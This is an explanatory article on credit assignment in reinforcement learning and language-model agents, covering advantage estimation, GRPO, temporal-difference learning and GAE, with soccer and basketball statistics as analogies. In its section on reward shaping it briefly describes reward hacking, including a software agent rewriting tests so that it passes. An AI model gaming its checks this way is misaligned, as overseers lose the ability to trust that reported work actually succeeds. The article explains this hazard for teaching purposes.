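# Crediting intermediate actions toward distant goals, and the reward hacking this invites

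## Why early actions are hard to credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a long sequence contributed to a later result. It comes up wherever a machine learns by trial and error, and it usually gets harder as the sequence gets longer. A chess program that wins after forty moves may have won because of a quiet pawn move in the opening, an exchange on move 25, or because its opponent overlooked a blunder on move 31. The result is a win in each case, so it doesn't show which of the forty moves the program should play more often.

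Language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another to carry out a task, face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a setup in which agents working on real software bugs from the SWE-bench collection averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A turn is one action, such as a tool call, and the response to it. A token is a word or part of one. At the end, the software either passes its tests or fails them.

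Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem in 1961. He observed that chess has a definite criterion of success, but that each win involves a vast number of internal decisions, and he asked how a learning machine could divide the credit among them. One method is to divide it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this could work only in machines whose decisions were largely independent of one another, and that such machines would be weak problem solvers. He cited a learning program by Richard Friedberg that generated short computer programs at random, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions they contained more likely to be chosen again. On extremely simple problems, it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought it did badly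 because success depended on groups of instructions working together, while Friedberg's method credited each instruction separately.

### A maze with three forks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, called the agent, can learn from rewards. A chain of right-or-wrong choices, which *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) uses to analyse credit, can illustrate all the field's basic terms. The chain is like a maze with three forks in a row. At each fork, one turn leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, which ends the attempt. The exit is past the third fork.

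A state is the situation the agent is in, here the fork it has reached. An action is something it can do there, such as turning left. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to choose actions. Suppose this agent's initial policy is to toss a fair coin at every fork. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. The maze gives 1 point at the exit and 0 everywhere else. This is an outcome reward, meaning one given only for the final result.

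The return is the total reward from a given moment on. Most systems give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a gamma of 0.9, the point at the exit counts for 0.81 at the first fork. With a gamma of 0.99, a reward three hundred steps away keeps only about 5 percent of its weight, so discounting alone weakens the link between an early action and a late result. The maze is short enough that we can ignore discounting and set gamma to 1.

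The value of a state is the average return that follows from it under a given policy. At the first fork the coin-tossing agent still has to guess right three times, so the value is 1/8. At the second fork it is 1/4, and at the third 1/2. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in s and following the policy afterward. The right turn at the first fork takes the agent from a state with value 1/8 to one with value 1/4, so its advantage is 1/8.

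| State | Value | Advantage of the right turn | Advantage of the wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fork | 1/8 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| Second fork | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Third fork | 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |

A learner that knew this table would have solved the credit assignment problem for the maze. Making an action with a positive advantage more likely improves the policy, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the advantage separates what an action contributes from what later actions contribute. In a real task, the agent has to estimate the table from its own attempts, and the earliest entries are the hardest to estimate because they are the smallest.

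### Learning from the final result alone

The most direct method is to let the agent make many attempts, then make every action in the successful ones more likely and every action in the failures less likely. GRPO, a training method for language models, does this by having the agent attempt the same task several times. It compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and gives every token in that attempt the same advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter attempts. In a long attempt, an agent may make one bad tool call near the start and do everything else right. If the task fails, GRPO penalises the dozens of good actions as heavily as the bad one. In the chess game, the blunder on move 31 gets as much credit as each of the other thirty-nine moves.

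Giving every action equal credit for the result works on average, because sound moves turn up in wins more often than blunders do, and the errors cancel out over enough games. But this can take a great many games. Suppose a final score is the sum of a hundred independent contributions with equal variance, one per action. The credit for any single action then includes the variation of the other ninety-nine, whose combined variance is ninety-nine times its own. With twice as many actions, the agent needs about twice as many attempts to estimate one contribution as accurately.

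Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect in a toy task. Their agent labelled images of handwritten digits and earned a point immediately for each correct label, and no label affected any later image. Perfect credit assignment would therefore have used a horizon of one step, crediting each point only to the label that earned it. The researchers instead made the training algorithm credit earlier actions too, with horizons of between 1 and 256 steps. Their analysis splits the noise in each policy update into a part inherent to the task and a part caused by imperfect credit assignment. The second part is zero at a horizon of one step and grows roughly in proportion to the horizon at longer ones. The number of labels the agent needed to reach 99 percent accuracy had a fairly close to linear relationship with the horizon,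 though less so for short horizons and large networks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives similar linear growth in one component of the noise for language-model agents, under simplifying assumptions.

Growth can be far worse than linear when an early action pays off only if all the later ones succeed as well. In the maze, three out of four attempts that begin with the right turn still end in a dead end. Li works out how many such attempts the agent must average before the advantage of the right turn is as large as the noise around it:

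n ≈ 1 / ((1 − p)² × P)

Here p is the probability that the policy takes the right turn at this fork, and P is the probability that it then takes the right turn at every remaining fork. P is a product with one factor for each remaining fork, so n grows exponentially with their number. The coin-tossing agent needs about 16 attempts for the first fork of the three-fork maze, about 2,000 with ten forks, and about 2 million with twenty. A better policy helps, but an agent that chooses correctly nine times in ten would still need about 76,000 attempts in a chain of 64 choices (as many as the turns in Zhang's software example).

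The maze is a harsh model because one wrong turn ends the attempt, whereas a software agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it and open another. Real tasks probably fall between the digit-labelling task, where no action depends on any other, and the maze, where every action depends on all that follow, so it is unwise to quote a single rate for the fall in signal per decision. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise presents this fall as a qualitative warning, with no proven rate.

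*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language-model agents. The researchers used GRPO to train a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation. The model completed 76.7 percent of the tasks with a shortest solution of at most four steps, but only 53.5 percent of those that required more than seven. Longer tasks are harder for many reasons, so this drop proves little about credit by itself. For more telling evidence, the researchers compared the credit that GRPO gave to the same action in the same state across different attempts. The credit was positive when later actions succeeded and negative when they failed. After the opposing updates cancelled, less than 20 percent of the learning signal was left. Some cancellation is expected when averaging over attempts, but this is an inefficient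 way to learn that an action was good.

Early actions are even harder to credit when success is rare. The coin-tossing agent gets through a ten-fork maze on average once in 1,024 attempts. If GRPO compares attempts in groups of eight, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a success. In the other groups, every attempt scores zero, whether it failed at the first fork or the tenth. Every score then equals the group average, so the policy does not change.

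### Prediction and payment

Early actions are hard to credit when there is no signal between the first action and the last. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks for language-model agents, describes nearly all the work it covers on scoring individual steps as an attempt to get such a signal without human labels for every step. There are two quite different ways to supply one.

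The first is to predict the return using a critic, the part of a learning system that produces value estimates, which are learned predictions of the return that will follow from a state under a given policy. Suppose a chess program's critic puts the chance of winning at 55 percent before a move and 70 percent after it. The program can credit the move with the 15-point rise without waiting for the game to end. If it goes on to lose, the later moves get the blame, because the estimate fell from 70 percent to zero during them. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to train a critic, adjusts each estimate towards the ones that come after it. In the maze, the agent can judge its first turn by comparing 1/8 with 1/4 instead of waiting for a rare exit, provided that the critic is accurate enough to distinguish two such small numbers.

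A value estimate adds nothing to the agent's reward. The agent earns a point only by winning, so if it reaches an excellent position and then loses, it earns zero.

The second way is to give the agent intermediate rewards, which it receives before the end for things its designers believe lead to the goal. Adding such rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. A designer might give the chess program 0.2 points for every piece it captures, on top of 1 point for a win. The program then gets feedback within a few moves, and since captures often help to win games, it may well learn the basics faster. But the designer has also changed what the program is trained to maximise. A loss with eight captures now returns 1.6 points, more than the 1.4 for a quick win with two captures, so training will favour the loss.

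A system optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal. The program that takes eight pieces and loses is an example. Removing the intermediate rewards does not remove this danger, because outcome rewards can be hacked too. For example, a software agent rewarded only for passing tests can rewrite the tests so that it passes.

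Still, intermediate rewards invite hacking more directly, because the agent can collect them without ever reaching the goal, and in many tasks it can collect the same one repeatedly. The difficulty of credit assignment makes this worse. A reward for a capture arrives right after the capture, with hardly any noise in between, so the agent quickly learns to connect the two. The capture's effect on the final result is harder to learn, because every later move adds noise and discounting weakens the signal further. A flat bonus for captures can change the best policy, although some other added rewards provably do not.

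A critic's predictions can also be wrong. It may overrate positions with extra pieces, and the program will then learn to seek them out for a while. But the program gets no reward for reaching them, and if the critic keeps learning from finished games, each loss from such a position lowers its estimate, whereas the 0.2 points for a capture stay fixed however many games the program loses.

A number that predicts reward can also be used as a reward. Minsky's remedy in 1961 included a unit that would learn which signals tended to come before a reward, then issue rewards of its own whenever those signals appeared. Minsky expected this to let a machine work through long chains of subproblems without a trainer, but he warned that the machine's values might drift until they no longer served any useful purpose.

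## How sports analysts credit actions that come before a goal

Sports analysts face the credit assignment problem with human players, and they mostly handle it by prediction. Soccer is a hard case because goals are rare. In January 2019, the Manchester City defender Aymeric Laporte played a through ball to Leroy Sané, who passed to Gabriel Jesus, who scored against Wolverhampton. Traditional statistics gave Jesus a goal, Sané an assist and Laporte nothing, although the attack depended on Laporte's pass. *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer* (2019) reports that shots and goals make up less than 1 percent of what most players do on the ball.

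Their comparison of several rating methods found that all of them start by valuing situations. A model estimates V(S), the value of a game state S, which is usually the chance that the team with the ball will go on to score. An action then earns the value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it:

credit for action i = V(Sᵢ) − V(Sᵢ₋₁)

The chess program with a critic credited its moves by the same subtraction, and temporal-difference learning uses a close relative of it.

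Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, work through the last goal of Barcelona's 3–0 win at Real Madrid in December 2017:

| Action | Chance of scoring before | Chance of scoring after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busquets passes towards the right flank | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Messi passes back to Busquets | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Busquets plays a through ball to Messi | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
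| Messi dribbles past a defender into the box | 0.03 | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| Messi passes backward to Vidal | 0.08 | 0.17 | +0.09 |
| Vidal scores | 0.17 | 1 | +0.83 |

The credits add up to 0.97, which is the 1 for the goal minus the 0.03 that the attack was worth at the start. This is no coincidence. Each action begins in the state where the last one ended, so every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

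[V(S₁) − V(S₀)] + [V(S₂) − V(S₁)] + … + [V(Sₙ) − V(Sₙ₋₁)] = V(Sₙ) − V(S₀)

If Vidal had missed, he would have lost 0.17 and the total would have been −0.03. Messi would have kept 0.14 for the dribble and the pass.

Errors in the model's estimates partway through an attack shift credit between players but don't change the total. Suppose the chance of a goal before Vidal's shot was really 0.30. Messi would then deserve 0.13 more credit and Vidal 0.13 less, but the attack's total would still be 0.97.

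A team also can't build up credit by passing in circles, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way forward. A flat bonus of 0.01 for every completed pass would let two defenders collect credit for ninety minutes without approaching the goal. Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing the best policy, relies on gains and losses canceling in the same way. In soccer the cancellation is exact because the analysts do not discount, so a value counts the same at the end of one action as at the start of the next.

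### Expected threat

All of this requires a value for each state. Expected threat, or xT, is one of the simplest ways to get it. Soccermatics' *Expected Threat*, a lesson in an online course, traces the name to a 2018 blog post by Karun Singh. Singh's method divides the pitch into zones and assumes that only the location of the ball matters. In each zone the team either shoots or tries to move the ball by a pass or a dribble, and this goes on until it scores or loses possession. The value of a zone z is therefore

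xT(z) = P(shoot) × P(goal) + P(move) × Σ P(move to z′) × xT(z′)

where the sum runs over all the zones z′ that the ball might reach. Analysts estimate the probabilities by counting: how often teams shot from the zone, how many of those shots went in, and where the moves ended up. Losing the ball adds nothing to the sum.

The formula looks circular, since each zone's value depends on the values of other zones. But it is only a set of linear equations, one for each zone. Take a pitch with two zones, midfield (M) and attack (A). From midfield the team never shoots. Its moves reach the attack 40 percent of the time, stay in midfield 40 percent of the time and lose the ball 20 percent of the time. In the attack it shoots 30 percent of the time, and 20 percent of those shots go in. Otherwise it moves the ball, which stays in the attack 40 percent of the time, goes back to midfield 40 percent of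 the time and is lost the remaining 20 percent. So:

xT(M) = 0.4 × xT(M) + 0.4 × xT(A)

xT(A) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × [0.4 × xT(A) + 0.4 × xT(M)]

The first equation makes midfield worth two thirds as much as the attack. Substituting that into the second gives xT(A) = 0.1125, so xT(M) = 0.075. A pass from midfield into the attack gets the difference, 0.0375, as credit. A pass back gets −0.0375, and losing the ball in midfield gets −0.075.

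These credits average out to zero, because a midfielder gains 0.0375 on 40 percent of moves and loses 0.075 on 20 percent. A positive credit means that an action turned out better than the average action from that zone, so the credit is a noisy estimate of the action's advantage.

A computer can also solve the equations by starting every zone at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. After one round, the attack is worth 0.06 and midfield is still worth zero, because the calculation so far includes only goals from the next action. After two rounds, the values are 0.0768 and 0.024. Each round carries the effect of a goal one action further back, until the values settle at 0.1125 and 0.075.

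Soccermatics' *Markov chains* solves a three-zone example by both methods. The centre of the pitch and the wing each have a 5 percent chance of producing a goal directly, but the centre is worth 0.15 and the wing 0.12, mainly because the ball moves to the penalty box twice as often from the centre as from the wing. Values from real matches vary much more. Soccermatics' *Evaluating actions* estimates that in the 2019–20 Premier League, a team with the ball right in front of goal had a 37.7 percent chance of scoring before the ball went out of play, compared with 0.6 percent at the centre circle.

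### Learning the values from recorded matches

Expected threat gives the same value to a fast counter-attack and a slow build-up against a packed defence if the ball is in the same zone. Decroos and colleagues designed VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities) to take more of the situation into account, and to count the danger at the other end too. An action's value is

value = change in P(score) − change in P(concede)

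where both probabilities refer to the next ten actions. A tackle that makes an opposing goal less likely can therefore earn as much as a good pass.

The researchers used records of 11,565 league games in the top divisions of seven European countries between 2012 and 2018. The records include the type, location, time, player and result of each action on the ball. For every game state, the researchers noted whether the team with the ball scored within the next ten actions and whether it conceded. They then trained a model built from decision trees to predict both outcomes from the last three actions and the score. The inputs included the distance and angle to goal and the time between actions, which is a rough indication of the speed of play. To rate a season, they trained the model only on earlier seasons.

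The method rates a pass using forecasts instead of expert judgment, and anyone can check those forecasts against what happened next. The forecasts are hard to make because only 1.5 percent of game states led to a goal scored within ten actions, and only 0.5 percent to a goal conceded. Decroos and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. For goals scored, their model's error was about 16 percent lower than that of a forecast that always gave the average rate. A version that used only the location of the actions reduced the error by about 4 percent, so the extra context helped. For goals conceded, the full model reduced the error by only about 3 percent. The defensive half of a VAEP rating therefore depends on much weaker predictions than the attacking half.

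The ten-action window keeps out many unrelated later events, the kind of noise that slowed learning in Hilton, Tang and Schulman's digit-labelling task. But if a patient move leads to a goal fifteen actions later, the training data records it as leading to no goal. Expected threat has no such cutoff within a possession.

A player's VAEP rating is the sum of his credits per 90 minutes, measured in goals. In the 2017–18 Premier League, Philippe Coutinho ranked first with 0.90, ahead of Mohamed Salah with 0.82 and Kevin De Bruyne with 0.64. Eden Hazard and Riyad Mahrez ranked fourth and fifth, although neither was in the top ten for goals, assists or the two combined. Gabriel Jesus ranked fifth in goals per 90 minutes but 204th of 305 players in VAEP.

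Decroos and colleagues note that their top ten players had a combined market value of €1.11 billion, against €947 million for the top ten in goals plus assists. This is weak evidence that their rankings are better, because transfer prices depend partly on reputation and the researchers do not trust them consistently. When their model ranked Everton's Jonjoe Kenny fourth among young players in England and Spain, they took the defender's €5 million price as a sign that the market undervalued him.

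### Where the two methods disagree

The choice of model can change an action's credit by a factor of five. Jesse and colleagues report that Laporte's pass raised expected threat from 0.013 to 0.078, a credit of 0.065 goals, and raised the VAEP value from 0.037 to 0.368, a credit of 0.33 goals. Both models use the same subtraction, so the whole difference comes from the values they assign to the game state before and after the pass.

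Jesse and colleagues also looked at kinds of action that the methods rate differently. Backward passes in a team's own half open up space but risk conceding a goal, and only VAEP accounts for that risk. VAEP also gives much more credit for winning the ball just before a counter-attack, because its inputs show that possession has just changed hands. Expected threat gives zero to most forward dribbles inside the penalty box because they are too short to leave the zone they start in, even though beating one defender there can make a goal far more likely.

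Expected threat, however, gives through balls to the edge of the box more credit on average than VAEP does. The researchers could not say exactly why, because VAEP's values come from complicated interactions among many inputs. They suggest that expected threat may better capture the gain in position. But an analyst can explain any expected threat value by looking up how often teams shoot, score and pass from the relevant zone.

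In the 2018–19 Premier League season, VAEP ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with goals per 90 minutes, compared with 0.11 for expected threat. Their correlations with assists were 0.37 and 0.40 respectively. So strikers do a little better under VAEP, and creative passers under expected threat. Jesse and colleagues argue that these low correlations show both measures are valuable because they capture something that goals and assists miss. But a low correlation isn't enough to show this, since a random number would correlate with goals even less. Stronger evidence would be that a player's rating in one season predicts how the team does with that player in the next.

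### Basketball and ice hockey

Analysts of other sports have used the same approach. For basketball, Cervone and colleagues developed expected possession value, the number of points a team can expect from its current possession given everything that has happened so far. If a pass to an open shooter raises this from 1.0 to 1.2 points, the pass is worth 0.2 points. Their model follows the movements of all ten players, which are missing from VAEP's event records. However, Decroos and colleagues point out that the basketball model values only three types of action on the ball.

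For ice hockey, Liu and Schulte used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that estimates action values, Q(s, a), and credited players with the changes in these estimates. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy as well, but they used it only to predict, from past professional games, what the teams' existing style of play would lead to.

### What the credits miss

State values describe average play, so they can be misleading as advice. In the two-zone example, a shot from the attack scores 20 percent of the time, while moving the ball leads to a goal only 7.5 percent of the time. If the team shot at every opportunity and still scored with 20 percent of its shots, the attack would be worth 0.2 and midfield 0.133. The passer would then get 0.067 for a pass forward instead of 0.0375, almost twice the credit for an identical pass, only because teammates changed what they did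 next.

Telling the team to shoot every time would also be risky. The 20 percent comes from shots that players chose to take, presumably when they had a clear view of the goal, and the extra shots would probably be worse. *Markov Framework for Learning and Reasoning in Soccer* makes the same distinction in reinforcement learning terms, explaining that a model fitted to records of matches describes the fixed policy that a team was following.

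Those records are also sparse. The pitch is large, seasons are short, and a team may have the ball in some places only a few times a year. The *Markov Framework* deals with this by starting with a typical team's habits and adjusting them to each team's own data, but it warns that even these data go out of date when players leave or the style of play changes. Even much larger datasets can produce odd values. In the Premier League estimates from Soccermatics, a team with the ball in its own six-yard box has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring, four times as high as at the centre circle. Taken literally, these estimates would give a midfielder credit for passing the ball all the way back to the goalkeeper. Perhaps teams often win the ball there just after their opponents have sent players forward, in which case the high value is due to the counter-attack rather than the location.

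Better estimates would not solve the problem of how to split credit between teammates. Jesse and colleagues measure the state after Laporte's pass at the moment when Sané had the ball under control. The rise of 0.33 therefore includes Sané's run and first touch, but VAEP gives all of it to Laporte. Any split between the two players, such as half each, would keep the same total. This helps make ratings hard to compare across clubs because, as Decroos and colleagues acknowledge, it is easier to make valuable passes to world-class teammates.

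Models that value only recorded events give no credit to players who never touch the ball. Much of defending is standing where an opponent would like to pass, and when this works, the pass never happens, so there is no event to value. *Contextual xT using Spatial Event Data* (Everett, 2023) proposes adding the positions of attackers and defenders to expected threat. This should improve the state values, but analysts would still have to decide which of the players who moved deserves the credit.

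Splitting credit between teammates also weakens the protection against passing in circles, because the credits cancel only for someone who receives all of them, including the negative ones. If a club paid each player according to their own expected threat, a midfielder could pass into the attack for a credit of 0.0375, get the ball back and do it again. The midfielder would keep earning, but the team would gain nothing because the teammate who returned the ball would lose 0.0375 each time.

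### A statistic that discouraged good shots

Basketball players sometimes protect a personal statistic at their team's expense. When a quarter is about to end and a player has the ball far from the basket, the best choice for the team is a long shot known as a heave. According to the Denver sports outlet DNVR, players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) have made 239 of 6,413 shots from beyond half court since 2013–14, or 3.7 percent. At three points each, an attempt yields about 0.11 points on average. Keeping the ball yields none, and a miss does the team almost no harm because the quarter is over.

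A miss lowered the player's shooting percentage, though. Stephen Curry of the Golden State Warriors took these shots anyway, and DNVR calculates that his 117 misses on them lowered his career three-point average by half a percentage point. Many contracts include bonuses for individual statistics, so even a small drop can cost a player money. Players found a way to look willing to shoot without risking a miss. They would take a dribble and hesitate just long enough for the buzzer to sound before they released the ball, as NBC Sports' *NBA will no longer count end-of-quarter heaves as a shot attempt* describes.

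The league first tried a different way of counting missed heaves in its development league and summer leagues. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Larry Brown Sports (2025), the league said a missed heave would count as a "team—not individual—missed field goal attempt". That September, the NBA's board of governors approved the change for the 2025–26 season. According to Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages* (2025), the rule applies to shots taken from at least 36 feet away, in the last three seconds of one of the first three quarters, on a play that started in the backcourt.

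Players responded almost at once. League data obtained by DNVR show 294 such shots through November 2025, compared with 151 by the same point a year earlier. Seven went in, up from three. Using play-by-play data from 2015–16 through 2025–26, James Kemper and Noah Liptack found that players took the shot on 58 percent of opportunities before the change and 94 percent after it, as quoted in *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

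Something else might have made players bolder that season, so Kemper and Liptack used fourth quarters, which the rule does not cover, as a comparison. They confirmed that the rule had a sharp and immediate effect. Differences among players also fit the explanation. Before the change, efficient shooters and players in the last year of a contract were the most reluctant to shoot, and the players with the least efficiency to protect changed their behaviour the least.

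Some people preferred the old system. The basketball writer Zach Lowe, quoted by DNVR, liked that it exposed players who cared more about their percentages than about winning. According to CBS Sports' *Richard Jefferson denounces cowardly NBA rule change*, Jefferson, a former player, called the change "cowardly" and objected that a successful heave still counts in a player's statistics while a miss no longer does.

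That imbalance leaves a smaller incentive problem. A player 38 feet from the basket with two seconds left might have time to move closer for a better shot. But a miss from inside 36 feet counts against their shooting percentage, so it is safer for their percentage to shoot from where they are.

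## How a learning agent passes credit backward

Soccer analysts calculate state values from finished matches, but a learning agent has to estimate them while it acts, and its estimates change what it does next. As its policy improves, the value of each state changes, so the agent has to correct its estimates again.

The process is a loop. The agent takes an action in state s and receives a reward r, which in most tasks is usually zero. It is now in a new state s′, and the critic estimates the return still to come from there. The agent compares this with the critic's estimate from one step earlier:

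δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This number, delta, is the temporal-difference error. It is positive if the step turned out better than the critic predicted and negative if it turned out worse. After each action, the agent uses the error to correct the critic, moving V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s′), and to change the policy, making the action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. Using one estimate to correct another, as the agent does when it uses V(s′) to correct V(s), is called bootstrapping.

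Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrates the idea with a weather forecaster who says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 50 percent, and on Tuesday that it is 75 percent. The forecaster can then raise the estimate for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

### A reward travels back one step at a time

Suppose an agent in the three-fork maze now takes the correct turn every time. The true value of every fork is 1 because the agent always reaches the exit. But the critic starts with estimates of zero, and each correction removes half of the temporal-difference error.

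| After attempt | First fork | Second fork | Third fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

In the first attempt, the errors at the first two forks are zero because the critic's estimates for those forks and the ones that follow them are all zero. Only reaching the exit produces an error, which raises the estimate for the third fork to 0.5. In the second attempt, the third fork's estimate is higher than the second fork's, so the second fork's estimate rises. The first fork's estimate rises in the third attempt.

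The expected threat calculation also carried the effect of a goal back by one action per round, but each round took only a little arithmetic, while here it takes a whole attempt. In a task with a hundred steps, the estimate for the first state would stay at zero until the hundredth success. Sutton noted this handicap and suggested correcting the last state first and working backward, so that a single success changes the estimate for the first state. The agent then has to store the attempt and wait until it ends.

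### From checkers to backgammon

The earliest well-known program to learn this way was Arthur Samuel's checkers player, described in 1959. According to Sutton, it compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to adjust the earlier one. Sutton studied the method apart from any larger program. He proved that, in a simple class of problems, its predictions converge on average to the correct values, which nobody had shown for any such method.

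*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that took the method much further. TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated the expected outcome of a backgammon position. It played both sides of every game. On each turn it scored all the positions it could legally reach and moved to the one with the best estimate, so it needed no separate policy. Its weights were random at first, and early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

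Within a few thousand games, the program had learned to hit the opponent's exposed pieces, protect its own and build points, which are spaces the opponent cannot land on. It received no reward for any of these. The network rated the resulting positions highly because they tended to lead to wins, so the program steered towards them long before the game ended.

Any critic shapes behaviour this way. A chess program whose critic rates an extra rook highly will learn to go after rooks, even though it gets reward only for winning. Confusing reward with value is the first practical pitfall listed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026).

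The estimates can also become more sensitive to context with experience. TD-Gammon at first gave each feature of the board a fixed value. Later it learned that holding its "7 point" is useful early in the game, as a barrier and a landing place, but becomes a liability once the other pieces are home. A fixed reward for holding that point would have kept encouraging the agent to hold it after it became a liability.

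With only the raw board as input, a network trained on 200,000 games matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. After Tesauro added some hand-designed features and a short search, TD-Gammon 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. For about thirty years, experts had opened with a risky move called slotting after certain rolls. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and after a few top players tried it with success, slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

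Tesauro credits part of this success to the dice, which pushed the program into a wide variety of positions. In games without dice, programs that trained against themselves had sometimes settled into strategies that worked only against their own narrow style of play.

### Waiting for the result or trusting the next estimate

An agent could instead wait until the attempt ends and move every estimate towards the return it received. Sutton gives an example in which the next estimate is a better target than the return, though the return can seem safer because it is a fact and the estimate is a guess. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one that the player knows from long experience to be lost 90 percent of the time. On this occasion the player wins anyway. The unfamiliar position is probably still bad, because the lucky win had nothing to do with it. Learning from the next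 estimate would make the position look bad, whereas learning from the return would make it look like a winning one.

Sutton also compared the two approaches in an experiment. A walker starts in the middle of a row of five states and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row at one end. The task is to estimate, for each state, the chance of leaving at the right-hand end. Each learner saw ten walks, and Sutton averaged the errors over 100 such sets. When the learners went through the same ten walks repeatedly until their estimates settled, the one that relied entirely on the next estimate did best and the one that relied entirely on final results did worst. When they saw each walk only once, a mixture of the two approaches did best, because relying entirely on the next estimate carried information back along the row too slowly.

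The general trade-off is between noise and bias. The full return is unbiased, or right on average, but it varies with luck and later decisions throughout the attempt. The next estimate varies much less, but if it is wrong, it is wrong in the same direction every time. In Sutton's example, the player might always win after reaching the position with the 90 percent losing record from the unfamiliar position. The critic would then give the unfamiliar position a poor estimate despite its perfect record.

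More attempts reduce noise, but they do not remove bias unless the critic improves. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues therefore consider bias more harmful than noise. They warn that bias can keep an algorithm from converging, or make it settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

### Generalised advantage estimation

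The method in their title, usually shortened to GAE, lets a designer choose how far to trust the critic. The formula had appeared in earlier work, but Schulman and colleagues analysed it and applied it to large neural networks. An action's credit is an estimate of its advantage, and it adds up the temporal-difference errors from that action onward, with less weight on later ones:

credit for action t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

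Lambda (λ) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, an action's credit is only its own temporal-difference error. At 1, the credit also includes all later errors, and only gamma reduces their weight. The critic's estimates between the action and the end then cancel, as they did in Barcelona's attack, and the credit equals the return minus the critic's estimate before the action.

For example, an agent takes three actions, and the attempt ends in a win worth 1. Gamma is 1, and the critic's estimates before each action are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

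| Action | Estimate before | Temporal-difference error | Credit at λ = 0 | Credit at λ = 0.95 | Credit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0, the second action gets negative credit because the critic's estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent will take that action less often even though the agent won. At λ = 1, the same action gets a credit of 0.5, because the agent went on to win from a state the critic had rated at 0.5.

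If the critic is right that the action reduced the chance of winning to 40 percent, an agent with λ = 0 gets the correct credit, −0.1, from one attempt. An agent with λ = 1 would reach the same credit only by averaging over many attempts. It would win 40 percent of them, for a credit of +0.5, and lose the other 60 percent, for a credit of −0.5. By the measure Li used for the maze, it would need about 24 attempts before the average was as large as the noise around it.

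Now suppose the critic is wrong, and the real chance of winning after the second action is 70 percent. At λ = 1 the average credit would be +0.2, so the agent would rightly learn to repeat the action. At λ = 0 the credit would stay at −0.1, and the agent would avoid the action until the critic corrected its estimate.

Schulman and colleagues found that λ values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, which keeps most of the weight on what actually happened. At λ = 0, bias led to poor performance. Their hardest tests involved simulated robots, including a two-legged one that learned to run from the equivalent of about six days of experience. The researchers updated the policy before retraining the critic, because a critic that had already overfitted the latest attempts would have zero error on them, leaving the policy nothing to learn from.

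### The discount horizon

Gamma (γ) limits how far ahead the agent takes consequences into account. The discount horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At that delay, a reward carries roughly 37 percent of its original weight. A gamma of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, and 0.999 gives 1,000. A reward's weight shrinks gradually with delay and is close to zero after several horizons.

More experience cannot remove this limit, because discounting is part of what the agent maximises. With a gamma of 0.99, two points that arrive after 100 steps are worth only 0.73 points now, so even an agent with perfect value estimates would prefer one point immediately.

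A 2020 project on the blog EFAVDB shows how discounting can prevent an agent from learning a useful first step. The agent starts in a room with a key, which earns nothing when the agent picks it up. It then spends time in a room with gifts that earn points immediately. Finally, it moves to a room with a goal, which is worth 5 points without the key and 20 with it. As the time in the gift room increased towards 200 steps, a standard actor-critic, which trains a policy and a critic together, levelled off at around 5 points because it had learned to reach the goal but not to fetch the key. In the longest version, the key's extra 15 points arrive at least 270 steps after the agent leaves the first room, and discounting with a gamma of 0.99 reduces them to about one point.

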